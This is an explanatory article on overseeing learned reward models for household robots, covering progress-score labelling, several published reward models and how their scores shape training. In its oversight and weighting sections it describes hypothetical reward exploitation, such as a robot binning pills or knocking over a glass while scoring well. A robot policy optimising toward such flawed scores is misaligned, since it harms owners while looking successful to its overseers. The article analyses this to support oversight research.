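# Oversight of learned reward signals for household robots

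## Household robots, learned rewards and what oversight means

General-purpose household robots do chores on request and have cameras, one or two arms and usually wheels or legs. Several companies began selling or trialling them during 2026. Their makers cannot program every chore step by step, so they train the robots, and many developers now do part of that training with a reward model. This is a network that takes video of a robot at work and scores how well the job is going. The scores replace human judgments and cover far more attempts than any person could watch. Training pushes the robot towards whatever scores high, so overseeing the robot has to include overseeing the scores.

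Suppose an owner tells such a robot to fold the laundry and clear the kitchen counter, then leaves for work. A basket of clean shirts is on the bed. The counter holds dirty plates, a wine glass, an opened letter, a box of pills and a carton of milk that may have gone off.

### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images, joint positions and the instruction into motor commands, many times a second. A rollout is one recorded attempt by a policy at a task. A rollout of the folding job might run from the first reach into the basket until the shirt lies on the stack or the floor.

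Training usually begins with imitation learning. A person performs the chore, a computer records the camera images and the person's movements, and training adjusts the policy until it produces similar movements in similar situations. Often the person does this by steering the robot from a distance, which roboticists call teleoperation. LeRobot's *Unfolding Robotics* is an open account of one such project, which spent about 131 hours collecting demonstrations on eight two-armed robots and ended with a policy that folds a random T-shirt nine times in ten. Sunday, the Californian company that makes a wheeled robot named Memo, instead has volunteers do housework in sensor gloves. Each glove costs about $200 to make, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026).

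Copying a human operator has limits. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, a robot maker's account of its training method, points out that the operator remembers more than the policy does, puts more thought into each decision and may see the scene from another angle. The recording may therefore not show the real reason for a movement, and the policy may instead learn to respond to a visible detail that was there by coincidence. For example, the operator might leave a letter on the counter because the owner asked for that. If the letter always lay against the wall, the policy may learn to leave things alone when they lie against walls.

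Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Each attempt by the policy receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes behaviour that earns high rewards more likely. Because nobody has to demonstrate the best movement, a robot can learn to fold faster than any operator showed it, but it can also learn to earn the reward without folding anything.

A robot's reward often comes long after the movement that earned or lost it. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, gives the example of a robot that fails to fit a portafilter, the handled coffee basket, into an espresso machine because it earlier grasped the portafilter at the wrong angle. To identify such earlier mistakes, the company trains a value function, a model that predicts how good a situation is relative to others. A good value function would give a low rating to a shirt gripped by the wrong edge, well before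 the fold comes out crooked.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, define a reward model as a map, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\hat{y} = F_\theta(g, e)$$

Here $g$ is the task specification, for instance the owner's sentence; $e$ is the evidence, such as video of the rollout so far; $\theta$ stands for the network's trained weights; and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The network often builds on a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text together. The verdict may be the probability that the task is done, a preference between two rollouts, or a progress reward, which is a running estimate, usually from 0 to 1, of how far the task has advanced. With three of six shirts on the stack, a good progress reward for folding would be near 0.5. The right value for the whole request, which also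 includes the counter, is a matter of opinion.

Some developers use the same model to control the robot and evaluate its performance. In *Learning to Fold*, an entry that won the online round of a 62-team garment-folding competition in 2026 and came second in the real-world final, one network predicts the robot's actions as well as its success and progress. The success and progress predictions guide training, detect failures during a run and help choose between candidate actions. Sharing one network is efficient, but an error in how it recognizes a folded sleeve, for example, can affect all three uses, with no separate model to catch it.

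### Why nobody can write the reward by hand

For one task in one laboratory, an engineer can write the reward as a formula. Liang and colleagues use the example of putting a bowl on a plate. The formula for this task combines the bowl's distance from its target with a success condition that the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. This works when a simulator or tracking system provides the bowl's position.

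No sensor directly measures whether a shirt is folded. A shirt is a deformable object, one that changes shape as the robot handles it, and "folded" is a judgement about that shape. The grading rubric in Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), the launch post for the model that runs Memo, shows some of what a definition needs. Every fold starts with five stars and loses one for each kind of flaw: corresponding edges that differ by more than two inches, more than two inches of excess material folded inward, a sleeve, leg or hood that sticks out by more than two inches, or a garment that overhangs the stack by more than a third of its width. One trained annotator graded each attempt and a second reviewed the grade. People can judge these flaws from video, but the robot's joint angles and gripper forces contain almost none of the information needed to do so.

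A clear counter is harder to define, because what counts as "clear" depends on the household. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot tidy a kitchen it had not been specifically trained on. They told it to gather the coffee bags in the middle and throw away the milk and orange juice cartons that had gone bad. A formula over object positions can check that a carton is in the bin, but not whether its contents had gone bad. The letter on the owner's counter raises the same problem, because one family may consider it rubbish while another still needs to reply to it.

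Layouts and objects also vary, enough that a policy that works well in some environments can fail in others. Sunday tested versions of its model with different amounts of broad pretraining. The version with no broad pretraining folded successfully 96% of the time in environments covered by its later training, but 14% of the time elsewhere. With full pretraining, there was no gap, in tests of 50 attempts each. An engineer who tuned a reward formula to one bedroom would have no reason to expect it to work in another.

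A reward model removes most of this labour, since one model can evaluate every task that someone can put into words. But it is harder for the developer to inspect. Anyone who can read the formula can notice that it has no term for the wine glass, whereas people have to test a network to find out what it rewards, because they can't read its weights in that way.

### What makes a home hard to oversee

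凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider reporting, cites Matei Ciocarlie, a professor of mechanical engineering at Columbia University, who describes the home as the ultimate unstructured environment. Furniture, pets and children all complicate the robot's movements and, for somewhat different reasons, the overseer's work.

Cameras miss much of the evidence an evaluator needs. The robot's own arm covers the far edge of the shirt, or a cupboard door hides where the glass went. A cautious evaluator would decline to give a verdict in such cases. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on recordings of real robots from up to three cameras, and found that all of them gave a score without signalling when the decisive view was missing.

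People in the home also change the room. If a child pulls a shirt off the stack, progress has really fallen, but the robot did nothing wrong. If somebody comes home and loads the plates into the dishwasher, the counter gets clearer without the robot's help. If the score depends only on the state of the room, both changes count as the robot's doing.

Chores also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and the president of Spelman College, notes in the Business Insider reporting that a dropped garment is usually unharmed, which makes laundry a fairly safe chore to start with. Folding also keeps the robot in one place, with a person bringing the clothes to it. The counter task has neither advantage, and a single mistake can break the glass or destroy what may be the only copy of the letter.

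In a simulator, the software records the exact position of every object, so a developer can check the reward model's score against what actually happened. A home has no such record. Often the only evidence is the video that the reward model itself scored, and a person who reviews it can't see anything the video doesn't show. There is also no engineer present to stop the robot, reset the scene and write down what happened, and in the example the owner is at work.

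### Oversight, and two kinds of error

Overseeing a learned reward means being able to notice what it credits, correct it, and hold someone answerable for it. Suppose the robot sweeps the pills into the bin along with the milk. The counter is clear, and the progress reward is 1.0. To notice the problem, somebody has to compare the score with what happened, which requires a record of both. To correct the reward, the maker has to change the reward model, retrain the policy, and check the result in kitchens that weren't used for the repair. A rule telling this robot to leave pills alone would fix the problem in only one kitchen. Answerability requires a person or company that chose the reward, can show what tests it passed, and bears the consequences, regardless of what the law requires.

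If the same robot knocks over the wine glass while reaching for a plate, and the score falls when the glass breaks, then the reward is right and the fault is in the policy. More training against the same reward will probably help. With the pills, the policy scored well on a reward that was wrong, so more training will make the robot throw pills away more reliably. The two accidents look much alike to an owner who sees only the damage. An investigator can tell them apart by running the recorded rollout through the reward model and comparing the score with a person's judgement.

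Errors like the one with the pills have also occurred with a real robot. Liang and colleagues cite experiments by Tian and colleagues in which learned reward models scored some behaviour too highly. The behaviour was unsafe or only superficially resembled the task, and human evaluators rejected it.

Errors in a reward model can affect a robot's behavior at home even if the maker used the model only in the laboratory, perhaps months earlier, because the policy keeps the habits it learned in training. A policy trained purely by imitation learns without a reward, so its faults come from the demonstrations or from how it generalized from them. Accident investigators therefore first need to know how the maker trained the robot.

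### Robots on sale and in trials in late 2026

The best-known product is NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X. The launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), gave a price of $20,000, or $499 a month, and said the first deliveries were planned for 2026. For a chore that NEO cannot do, the owner books a 1X "Expert" to guide the robot remotely. 1X's product page, *NEO*, gives laundry as an example. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the robot in October 2025, a human operator controlled every action, according to DroneXL (2025). *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, still described a $20,000 robot that works under an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

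A remote operator is a kind of overseer, since a person is watching and can stop the arm before the pills reach the bin. The operator's work is also used for training, and Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, told Stern that the company cannot improve the product without owners' data. But remote operation lets a stranger see into the home. Owners can require authorization, blur people and mark no-go zones, according to Particle News, though The Robot Report still considers the cameras and microphones a risk, even with vetted operators and encrypted data. A week of clear counters may also reflect the operator's skill, so outsiders cannot tell how good the policy is without knowing how much of the time the robot was operated remotely.

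Sunday publishes the share of task time its robot, Memo, works without remote operation. In autumn 2026 it put Memo into 20 homes that were new to the robot, choosing the families from its waiting list. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reported 121 folding sessions over several weeks, 1,860 garments, no hardware failures, and 99.8% of task time without remote operation. In July a successful fold had taken Memo 2 minutes 19 seconds on average. At that pace, 1,860 garments would take about 72 hours, and the remaining 0.2% would be roughly nine minutes. This is remarkable independence for a home robot, but the percentage doesn't measure how many folds came out well or whether Memo disturbed anything else in the room.

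In Sunday's July evaluation, Memo successfully folded clothes in 778 of 785 autonomous attempts (99.1%) in unseen homes. The test covered commonly folded clothes and excluded socks, bras and underwear. Memo is also learning to vacuum, organize toys and make coffee, but Sunday has not yet tested those skills in the same way. The evaluation also did not measure performance on kitchen-counter tasks.

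Other makers are at earlier stages, or have released less:

- Weave Robotics opened preorders in July 2026 for Isaac 1, at $7,999 or $449 a month. The company intends it to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms, according to PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). In August Weave expected to start deliveries later in the year.
- GigaAI has a trial of 100 SeeLight S1 robots in Wuhan. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, reported in June that the robots had already entered household testing, while China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026), a day later, put the start in the third quarter. The breakfast that Shen and Du describe, with chicken from the microwave in under eight minutes, took place in a model apartment.
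- Figure designed its Figure 03 humanoid partly for homes. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said of the launch film that nothing in it was teleoperated, as The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors* reported. That is a statement about a film, and gives no rate of remote help in a customer's house.

1X does not disclose, in its launch statement or on its product page, whether it trains NEO with a learned reward. Sunday does not disclose this for Memo in its ACT-2 post either, and left the details of its later training stage to a separate technical post. IT之家 describes that stage as autonomous practice with continual error correction. Such practice needs some signal that marks an attempt as an error, which could come from a human grader, a hand-written check or a reward model. The launch coverage of Isaac 1, SeeLight S1 and Figure 03 does not establish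 whether those robots were trained with a learned reward. Physical Intelligence, however, has disclosed that it trains a value function and what the function is for. Unless the other makers disclose as much, an outsider who finds the pills in the bin can establish what the robot did, but not whether its training had rewarded that action.

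## How a progress score is computed from video

The progress scores a reward model gives depend first on how someone labelled its training videos. Each video comes with a target score, or label, for every frame, and training adjusts the network's weights until its output is close to the labels. No sensor can supply these labels, so someone has to define progress in a way that is easy enough to apply to thousands of hours of video.

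### Elapsed time as the label

The definition of progress that takes the least work is based on elapsed time. An operator steers the robot through a task successfully, and a script gives each frame $t$ of the $T$-frame recording the label $t/T$. The first frame gets almost 0 and the last gets 1, and nobody has to watch the video. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe labels based on time order as the most common fully automatic kind, and say that these labels assume progress increases steadily with time.

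That is roughly true of picking up a cup, but not of folding a shirt. One shirt comes out of the basket nearly flat and the operator smooths it in a few seconds, but the next comes out in a ball and takes longer to smooth than to fold. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SARM* that the same fully flattened shirt can be labeled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

A network can still learn from contradictory labels. If training penalizes the squared error, the best possible output for a flat shirt is the average of all the labels that flat shirts received. With enough recordings, that average may be usable, which is probably why some large systems still base labels on elapsed time. But the average depends on how quickly the operators worked, and the labels also keep rising while a robot waits, drops the shirt or tugs at the wrong hem.

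### Stages with fixed shares

SARM replaces most of the clock with stages. The team wrote a protocol that divides T-shirt folding into named stages, and annotators watched the video from the overhead camera and marked where each stage began and ended. A script then worked out what share of a recording each stage takes up on average. The label for frame $t$ is

$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar{\alpha}_k\,\tau_t, \qquad \tau_t = \frac{t - s_k}{e_k - s_k}$$

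Here $k$ is the current stage, $s_k$ and $e_k$ are its first and last frames in this recording, $\bar{\alpha}_k$ is its average share, and $P_{k-1}$ is the sum of the shares of all earlier stages. Progress is $P_{k-1}$ plus $\bar{\alpha}_k$ times the finished fraction of the current stage. If a task has three stages with shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the progress label halfway through the second stage is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35, whether the operator took ten seconds or two minutes to get there.

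For T-shirts, the shares were 5% for grabbing the shirt, 5% for moving it to the centre, 25% for flattening it, 55% for folding it and 10% for putting it in the corner. A flat shirt that is ready to fold therefore always gets a score of 0.35. The team applied a finer protocol to a separate set of recordings. It splits the folding into five motions and also gives a flat shirt a score of 0.35.

The labels still depend on time, though. Within a stage, the label rises evenly from frame to frame, so a pause in the middle of a fold raises it as much as folding for the same length of time. Each stage's share of the score also reflects how long that stage usually takes, which may have little to do with how much it matters to the owner. If someone labelled the kitchen-counter task this way, carrying the plates might account for 0.8 of the score and dealing with the opened letter for 0.02.

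These labels don't cover failure. Annotators marked the start and end of every mistake, and the team then excluded the recordings that contained one, along with any that lacked part of the prescribed sequence. The labels therefore contain no scores for a dropped shirt, a half-finished recovery, or a good fold that follows a different procedure.

### How SARM turns images into a score

At each moment, SARM receives the robot's joint positions and nine images from the overhead camera: the first frame of the attempt and eight more at one-second intervals. An existing model called CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers, and a transformer, a network that relates the items of a sequence to one another, combines the results. Only the first frame has a position marker. If every frame had one, the network could have learned to base its score on elapsed time instead of the state of the shirt.

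SARM then uses two output layers, called heads. The stage head gives a probability for each stage, and SARM picks the most likely one. The progress head takes that stage as an extra input and estimates what fraction of it is done. The formula above combines the stage and the fraction into a score. A mistake about the stage can therefore cause a large jump in the score. For example, a shirt halfway through folding should score about 0.63, but if the stage head classifies the scene as the final placement, the score is at least 0.90.

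The recordings contain no failures, so the team made artificial ones with a technique called video rewind. During training, a script adds up to four earlier frames, in reverse order, to the end of a sequence, so the shirt appears to unfold and the correct score falls. The technique comes from ReWiND, an earlier reward model without stages.

Chen and colleagues tested SARM on 36 rollouts by a real folding robot, of which 12 succeeded, 12 partly succeeded and 12 failed. A fixed rule converted each score curve into one of these three verdicts. For example, a success needed a final score above 0.8 and an average above 0.6 over the last third of the attempt. SARM's curves gave the right verdict for 35 of the 36 rollouts, and ReWiND's for 27. A version of SARM trained without rewound video got 30 right, and its scores were too optimistic. However, this version had a slightly lower mean squared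 error than the full one on recordings of successful human demonstrations (0.008 against 0.009), so a developer who tested only on those recordings would have picked the wrong model.

The test was small, with 36 rollouts at one workstation. The cutoff between "partly succeeded" and "failed" was the median score of the unsuccessful rollouts, which nobody could know while the robot was still running. On a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, SARM classified 30 of 36 rollouts correctly and missed two of the 12 real successes.

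One failed folding rollout is more informative than the totals. The robot had nearly finished when it crumpled the shirt and then put the heap in the corner where folded shirts go. ReWiND's score for this ending was high, but SARM's fell, even though its labels contained no moment at which progress was really lost. Rewinding evidently teaches something that carries over to real failures.

It is less clear how far this carries over to real drops, because they don't look like reversed video. In a reversed fold, the gripper returns the sleeve along the exact path it came, whereas in a real drop the cloth slips out and lands in a new shape while the empty gripper keeps moving. The difference is larger for a wine glass, since a reversed success always ends with the glass standing where it started, never in shards. Zhang and colleagues warn that physically implausible synthetic failures introduce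 artefacts that can be exploited.

### Comparing attempts: Robometer

SARM needs people to mark stages for every new task, which rules it out for a robot that takes any request an owner can phrase. The usual way around this is to fine-tune a VLM on recordings of very many tasks. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, did so with a model of four billion parameters, and gave it three outputs:

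- Progress is a score from 0 to 1 after each frame, based only on the frames up to that point. For expert recordings the label is once again $t/T$.
- Success is an estimate, also after each frame, of whether the task is complete. The label is 0 until the last frame and 1 there. Operators often let the recording run on after finishing, so the team looked at ten recordings from each source to find where the task really ended.
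- Preference is a judgement about two videos: which of them carries out the instruction better?

Robometer has a preference output so that it can train on recordings of failed attempts that have no progress labels. People can't easily decide whether a botched fold deserves 0.3 or 0.5, and the right value may go up and down several times during a failed attempt. They can much more easily say that a successful fold is better than a botched one.

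A script builds the pairs in three ways. It can match a good attempt with a worse one at the same task. It can rewind part of an expert recording and mark the forward version as better, with progress labels that fall during the reversed part. Or it can take two videos of different tasks and keep only one instruction. It then marks the video that matches the instruction as better and labels the other as 0 progress throughout, however well the robot performs in it.

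The training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Most show successful attempts. The sources that mix good and bad attempts contribute about 140,000 recordings, and about 102,000 of those come from simulators. Real-world recordings of failures with cloth, glass or liquid are a small part of the training set.

Training on failed recordings helps a progress score distinguish failure from success. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer with and without these recordings and tested each version on recordings from scenes outside the training data. They measured how well the final scores ranked failed, middling and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The result was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with preferences added, and 0.64 with the failed recordings added as well. The correlation between score and elapsed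 time on successful videos barely changed across the three versions (0.93, 0.95 and 0.94), so a score can rise smoothly through successful videos and still be poor at separating good attempts from bad ones. In the best version, the final scores of successful attempts were on average 0.32 higher than those of failed ones, which leaves a lot of room for overlap.

When a real failed attempt has no progress score of its own, Robometer learns only that it was worse than another attempt, not how much progress was lost or when. Its training data has no labels for contact force or grip, so a glass that is about to slip looks fine until it visibly moves. Robometer also has no safety output, though the team suggests adding one, and it uses only eight frames per attempt. Zhang and colleagues note that repeated actions look nearly identical to a model without memory. If a robot is folding six shirts,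 for example, folding the second looks much like folding the fifth unless the stack is in view.

The mismatched instructions also have a weakness. If a script pairs a video of shirt folding with an instruction about a drawer, the network can reject the pair just because the video shows no drawer. A household robot is more likely to make a wrong-object failure, in which it does the requested action to the wrong object. For example, it might put a plate in the sink when the owner asked for the wine glass to go there. Random pairing will seldom produce such near misses, but Robometer's training set includes some deliberate ones among about 45,000 examples from another project, RoboReward.

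### Grading the whole attempt: RoboReward

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) replaces the running score with a single grade for the state at the end of an attempt. Its model receives the instruction and the video of the whole attempt. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, and a 2 means a small but insufficient change. A 3 means good progress that still violates a major requirement or several requirements, a 4 means that one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means that everything is as requested. The team chose five grades because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale. In simulation, policies learned about as fast from the five grades as from a continuous scale.

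Most of the source videos showed successful demonstrations and so had a grade of 5. To get examples with lower grades, the team kept the videos and changed the instructions. A VLM describes what happens in a video, and a language model proposes other instructions for which the same video would get a lower grade. For example, if the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the video shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot moved the pepper. The same video shows no success on "clean the pot on the stove". A final automatic check removes examples whose grade does not fit. Because the new instruction can name objects that are in the scene, the network has to identify what the robot did to which object.

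The second trick was to cut successful videos short at early, middle and late points and keep the original instruction. This teaches the network to recognize unfinished work but not failed work, because a clipped video shows a competent robot stopping mid-movement, whereas a failing robot usually keeps going.

The benchmark has 2,831 examples whose grades people checked one by one. The larger RoboReward model, with eight billion parameters, was off by 0.665 of a grade on average, the best result among 22 models. GPT-5 mini, a small general-purpose model that OpenAI released in August 2025, came close with 0.691. Before the extra training, the VLM underlying RoboReward was off by 0.892. On recordings of one two-armed robot, however, RoboReward's error was 1.394, enough to confuse a near miss with a failure.

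The contribution of the artificial negatives is less clear. When Lee and colleagues retrained their smaller, four-billion-parameter model without them, its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450. But on RoboArena, a part of the benchmark containing 1,000 attempts by real policies, with real failures that people had scored, the negatives made practically no difference. The error was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without. The team argues that the negatives help everywhere except RoboArena, which covers a single type of robot for which the training data already included real failures. That may be right, but the failures in the rest of the benchmark are relabelled or clipped successes, made by the same procedure as the training data. The large improvement therefore shows that the model learned to recognize this kind of failure, and gives weaker evidence about natural failures on other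 robots.

The rubric covers only the final state, so a model trained on the grades does not learn from them when an attempt went wrong or what side effects it had. A robot that drops a clean shirt on the floor before folding it neatly has still met every requirement in the instruction, as has one that clears the counter but breaks something the instruction did not mention.

### Scores from a VLM without reward training

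General VLMs have already learned a lot about shirts, kitchens and what "folded" means, so some researchers try to get progress scores from them without labels or further training. The best-known attempt is Generative Value Learning (GVL), which gives a VLM the frames of a video in shuffled order and prompts it for a completion percentage for each. Shuffling keeps the model from simply raising the percentage with each frame.

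GVL's performance depends heavily on which VLM it uses. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) tested it on successful recordings from 33 robot datasets and measured how well the order of the scores matched the order of the frames, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The result was 0.57 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.22 with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, and about zero with Molmo2, another open model. The team suspected that the open models were good enough at video understanding but bad at writing down numbers.

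Their own method, TOPReward, therefore asks for no number. It shows the VLM the video up to frame $t$, followed by a statement that the video shows a robot completing the given task, and asks whether this is true. It then reads the probability that the VLM's next word would be "True":

$$r_t = \log p_\theta(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

With this method Qwen3-VL-8B went from 0.22 to 0.87, slightly above Robometer's 0.84 on the same recordings. But the measure only checks that scores rise over a successful video, so a score that simply tracked elapsed time would get a perfect 1 whatever the instruction was. TOPReward does respond to the instruction. When Chen and colleagues ran it on 150 successful videos with the wrong instructions, the average score fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which means that "True" became about 29 times less likely.

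The raw score is the logarithm of a probability, so it has no lower limit. The team rescales each video's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This can be done only after the attempt is over, and it makes failures look like successes. Suppose a robot never gets beyond the first sleeve, and the raw score creeps from −6 to −5. The probability of "True" has risen only from 0.2% to 0.7%, but the rescaled curve still reaches 1. The team uses rescaled scores only to study the course of a single video, and compares different attempts by their raw scores. Anyone reading a TOPReward curve therefore needs to know whether it shows raw or rescaled scores.

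TOPReward has no training labels of its own, so how neat a fold must be before "True" becomes likely depends on the VLM's general training. A VLM that cannot detect a two-inch mismatch between edges will not apply Sunday's folding rubric, even if the instruction contains it. Wrapping the question in the usual chat format can also make the scores much worse, which may partly explain why TOPReward did worse than GVL with Gemini, whose interface requires that format. A maker that updates the VLM or its interface could change the reward without intending to.

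### Scores tied to a written procedure: ProcVLM

*ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) returned to stages and used a large VLM in place of annotators. The VLM divided about 400,000 recordings into subtasks and described what remained to be done, producing 60 million annotated frames. For a final round of training, people selected roughly 15,000 recordings in which the subtask divisions closely matched the video.

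Unlike SARM, ProcVLM limits how much a subtask's duration can affect its weight. Each weight must be between 0.75 and 1.25 times an equal share, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. In the earlier example, the three stages last 10%, 50% and 40% of the time, so their weights are 0.75, 1.25 and 1.2 times an equal share, which scale to about 0.23, 0.39 and 0.38. The short first stage counts for more than twice as much as under SARM's formula. That seems closer to how an owner would judge it if the stage was, for instance, taking the pills off the counter before wiping it.

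Within a subtask, the label rises with the amount of visible change between frames, so it barely rises when the robot stands still. But if the robot tugs at the same hem five times, the label rises with each tug because the picture changes. Change in either direction counts as positive, so the label can slow down or stop but never fall, and the formula cannot by itself represent a setback.

When ProcVLM scores a new video, it first writes out the current stage and the remaining steps, and then a separate head produces the number. The text only partly explains the score, because the number comes from the network's internal state and nothing in the design forces it to agree with the text. Training without the written reasoning made the results only slightly worse, whereas leaving out the large annotated dataset made them much worse. The text still seems helpful for oversight, because a person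 can read the list and notice that "put the pills back" is not on it.

On unfamiliar simulated tasks, ProcVLM's scores matched the order of events with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.53 for Robometer. On successful attempts in another dataset of real-robot recordings, the correlation was only 0.49. It rose to 0.91 after Feng and colleagues gave the model one successful demonstration of each task, though they note that part of the gain may come from fitting that demonstration. A manufacturer could supply demonstrations of common chores, but not of a chore that an owner has just thought of. Errors in how the annotating VLM divides a task into subtasks also carry over into the labels. If it leaves out a step, such as checking whether the milk has gone off, ProcVLM learns that the procedure is complete without it.

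### Labels from real failures

Reversed, clipped and relabelled videos are all made from successful attempts. The alternative is to let a robot fail and have people label what happened, which *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did on a small scale. SARM2, the successor to SARM, replaces the stages of each task with 21 basic movements that recur across many tasks, so a new chore doesn't need its own stage protocol. Its label is $-(T-t)/T$, the fraction of time remaining with a minus sign. This equals $t/T - 1$, so the label again depends on elapsed time. The team found it easier to adapt to rollouts of varying length. SARM2 relies on the recognized movement and rewound frames to keep the network from simply estimating elapsed time.

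Before the robot begins to practise on its own, people annotate about 100 rollouts from the earliest and weakest version of its policy, and Chen and colleagues fine-tune SARM2 on them. People add no more labels during practice. As the policy improves, it will presumably stop making its early mistakes and start making different ones, but SARM2 will have human labels only for the early mistakes.

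## How the score shapes the robot's behaviour

A progress score affects a robot only when a developer uses it. The developer can use it to choose among finished attempts, to decide how closely a policy should imitate each part of a demonstration, to indicate to the policy during training which movements worked out well, or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. Optimization pressure roughly rises in that order, with exceptions. For example, picking the best of a thousand attempts can exert more pressure than mildly reweighting demonstrations.

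### Choosing among finished attempts

Suppose a robot folds the same shirt ten times and the developer keeps the attempt with the highest final score, perhaps as an example for later training. The reward model only has to rank the attempts correctly. It doesn't matter whether a good fold scores 0.7 or 0.95, or how the score changed during the attempt.

The best current models are fairly good at ranking finished attempts. In their survey, Liang and colleagues compared final scores with how much of the task each attempt had completed. Three evaluators, including the general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the top score to the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of cases, against fewer than half for a random choice. TOPReward did worse than chance. RoboReward was among the best at filtering. The top tenth of attempts by its grades contained about twice the usual share of complete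 ones. But it also responded to the fewest setbacks, so a model can be good at ranking finished attempts and still be poor at tracking an attempt in progress.

Selecting the highest-scoring of several attempts can only yield behaviour the policy already produces. If the policy throws the pills away in one of every hundred attempts to clear the counter, and the score always ranks those attempts first, the highest-scoring of ten attempts will be one of them about 10% of the time. That is nearly ten times the original rate, but the policy hasn't changed, and a person can watch the video of the chosen attempt before anyone uses it.

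### Weighting demonstrations with RA-BC

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, gives every recorded action equal weight, including fumbles. Chen and colleagues, who built SARM, instead give each short segment of a demonstration a weight that depends on how much the score rose during it. They call this reward-aligned behaviour cloning (RA-BC).

For a segment of $\Delta$ actions that starts at time $t$, RA-BC takes the change in the progress score $\phi$ and maps it to a weight between 0 and 1:

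$$\hat{r} = \phi(o^{t+\Delta}) - \phi(o^{t}), \qquad \tilde{w} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\hat{r} - (\mu - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Here $o$ stands for the camera images and joint positions, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes so far in training. "Clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.02, the weight rises from 0 at a change of −0.02 to 1 at a change of 0.06. A segment with no progress gets a weight of 0.02/0.08 = 0.25, and one that gains 0.04 gets 0.06/0.08 = 0.75, so the policy's errors on the second segment count three times as much.

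Chen and colleagues then override most of this ramp with a threshold of 0.01. Any gain above the threshold gets a weight of 1 and any loss gets 0, so the ramp applies only to gains between 0 and 0.01. In the example, the segment that gains 0.04 moves up to 1 and the one without progress stays at 0.25. A segment lasts 25 actions, or about 0.8 seconds, so gaining 0.01 per segment means folding a whole shirt in roughly a minute and a half. Only about 5% of the demonstrations were that fast, so RA-BC is largely a preference for fast segments.

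Suppose someone has left a wine glass on the folding table, and the robot's arm knocks it over during a fold that raises the score by 0.04. SARM's stages for this task describe only the shirt, so nothing in its labels would make the score fall. The segment gets the same weight as a clean fold, 0.75 on the ramp or 1 with the threshold. The policy then learns the whole movement, including the swing that hit the glass.

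Weighting can even make the robot careless more often than the human operators were. Suppose 10% of the segments near the glass are careless and gain 0.04, while the other 90% go slowly around it and gain nothing. On the ramp, the careless segments have a total weight of 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 and the careful ones 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The careless segments therefore have 25% of the total weight, or about 31% with the threshold.

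For folding itself, RA-BC helped a great deal. Chen and colleagues trained the same base policy in four ways and gave each version 12 attempts from a flat shirt and 12 from a crumpled one:

| Training | Folded from flat | Folded from crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours of demonstrations, equal weights | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| The 20 hours of demonstrations under two minutes, equal weights | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
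| All demonstrations, RA-BC with ReWiND's scores | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All demonstrations, RA-BC with SARM's scores | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The last two rows differ only in the reward model, which suggests that its accuracy matters even at this modest pressure. Each row covers 12 attempts, so the gap between 3 and 8 successes could partly be luck, but luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between 0 and 8. An attempt counted as a success if the robot made a neat fold in the right corner within the time limit, even if it disturbed other things.

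### RECAP: telling the policy which movements worked

RA-BC can at best copy the good parts of what people did. To do better, a robot has to learn from its own attempts. Physical Intelligence does this with a method called RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The resulting policy, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

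A person labels each attempt a success or a failure after it ends. The reward is −1 for every time step, then 0 at the end of a success or a large penalty at the end of a failure. RECAP's value function learns to predict the sum of the remaining rewards, using the camera images and the instruction. That sum is minus the number of steps left if the attempt is going to succeed, and much lower if it is going to fail. The company rescales these predictions to lie between −1 and 0. RECAP doesn't need annotators to mark stages, as SARM did.

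The value function then makes it possible to judge each movement by its advantage, which is how much better things went than predicted:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

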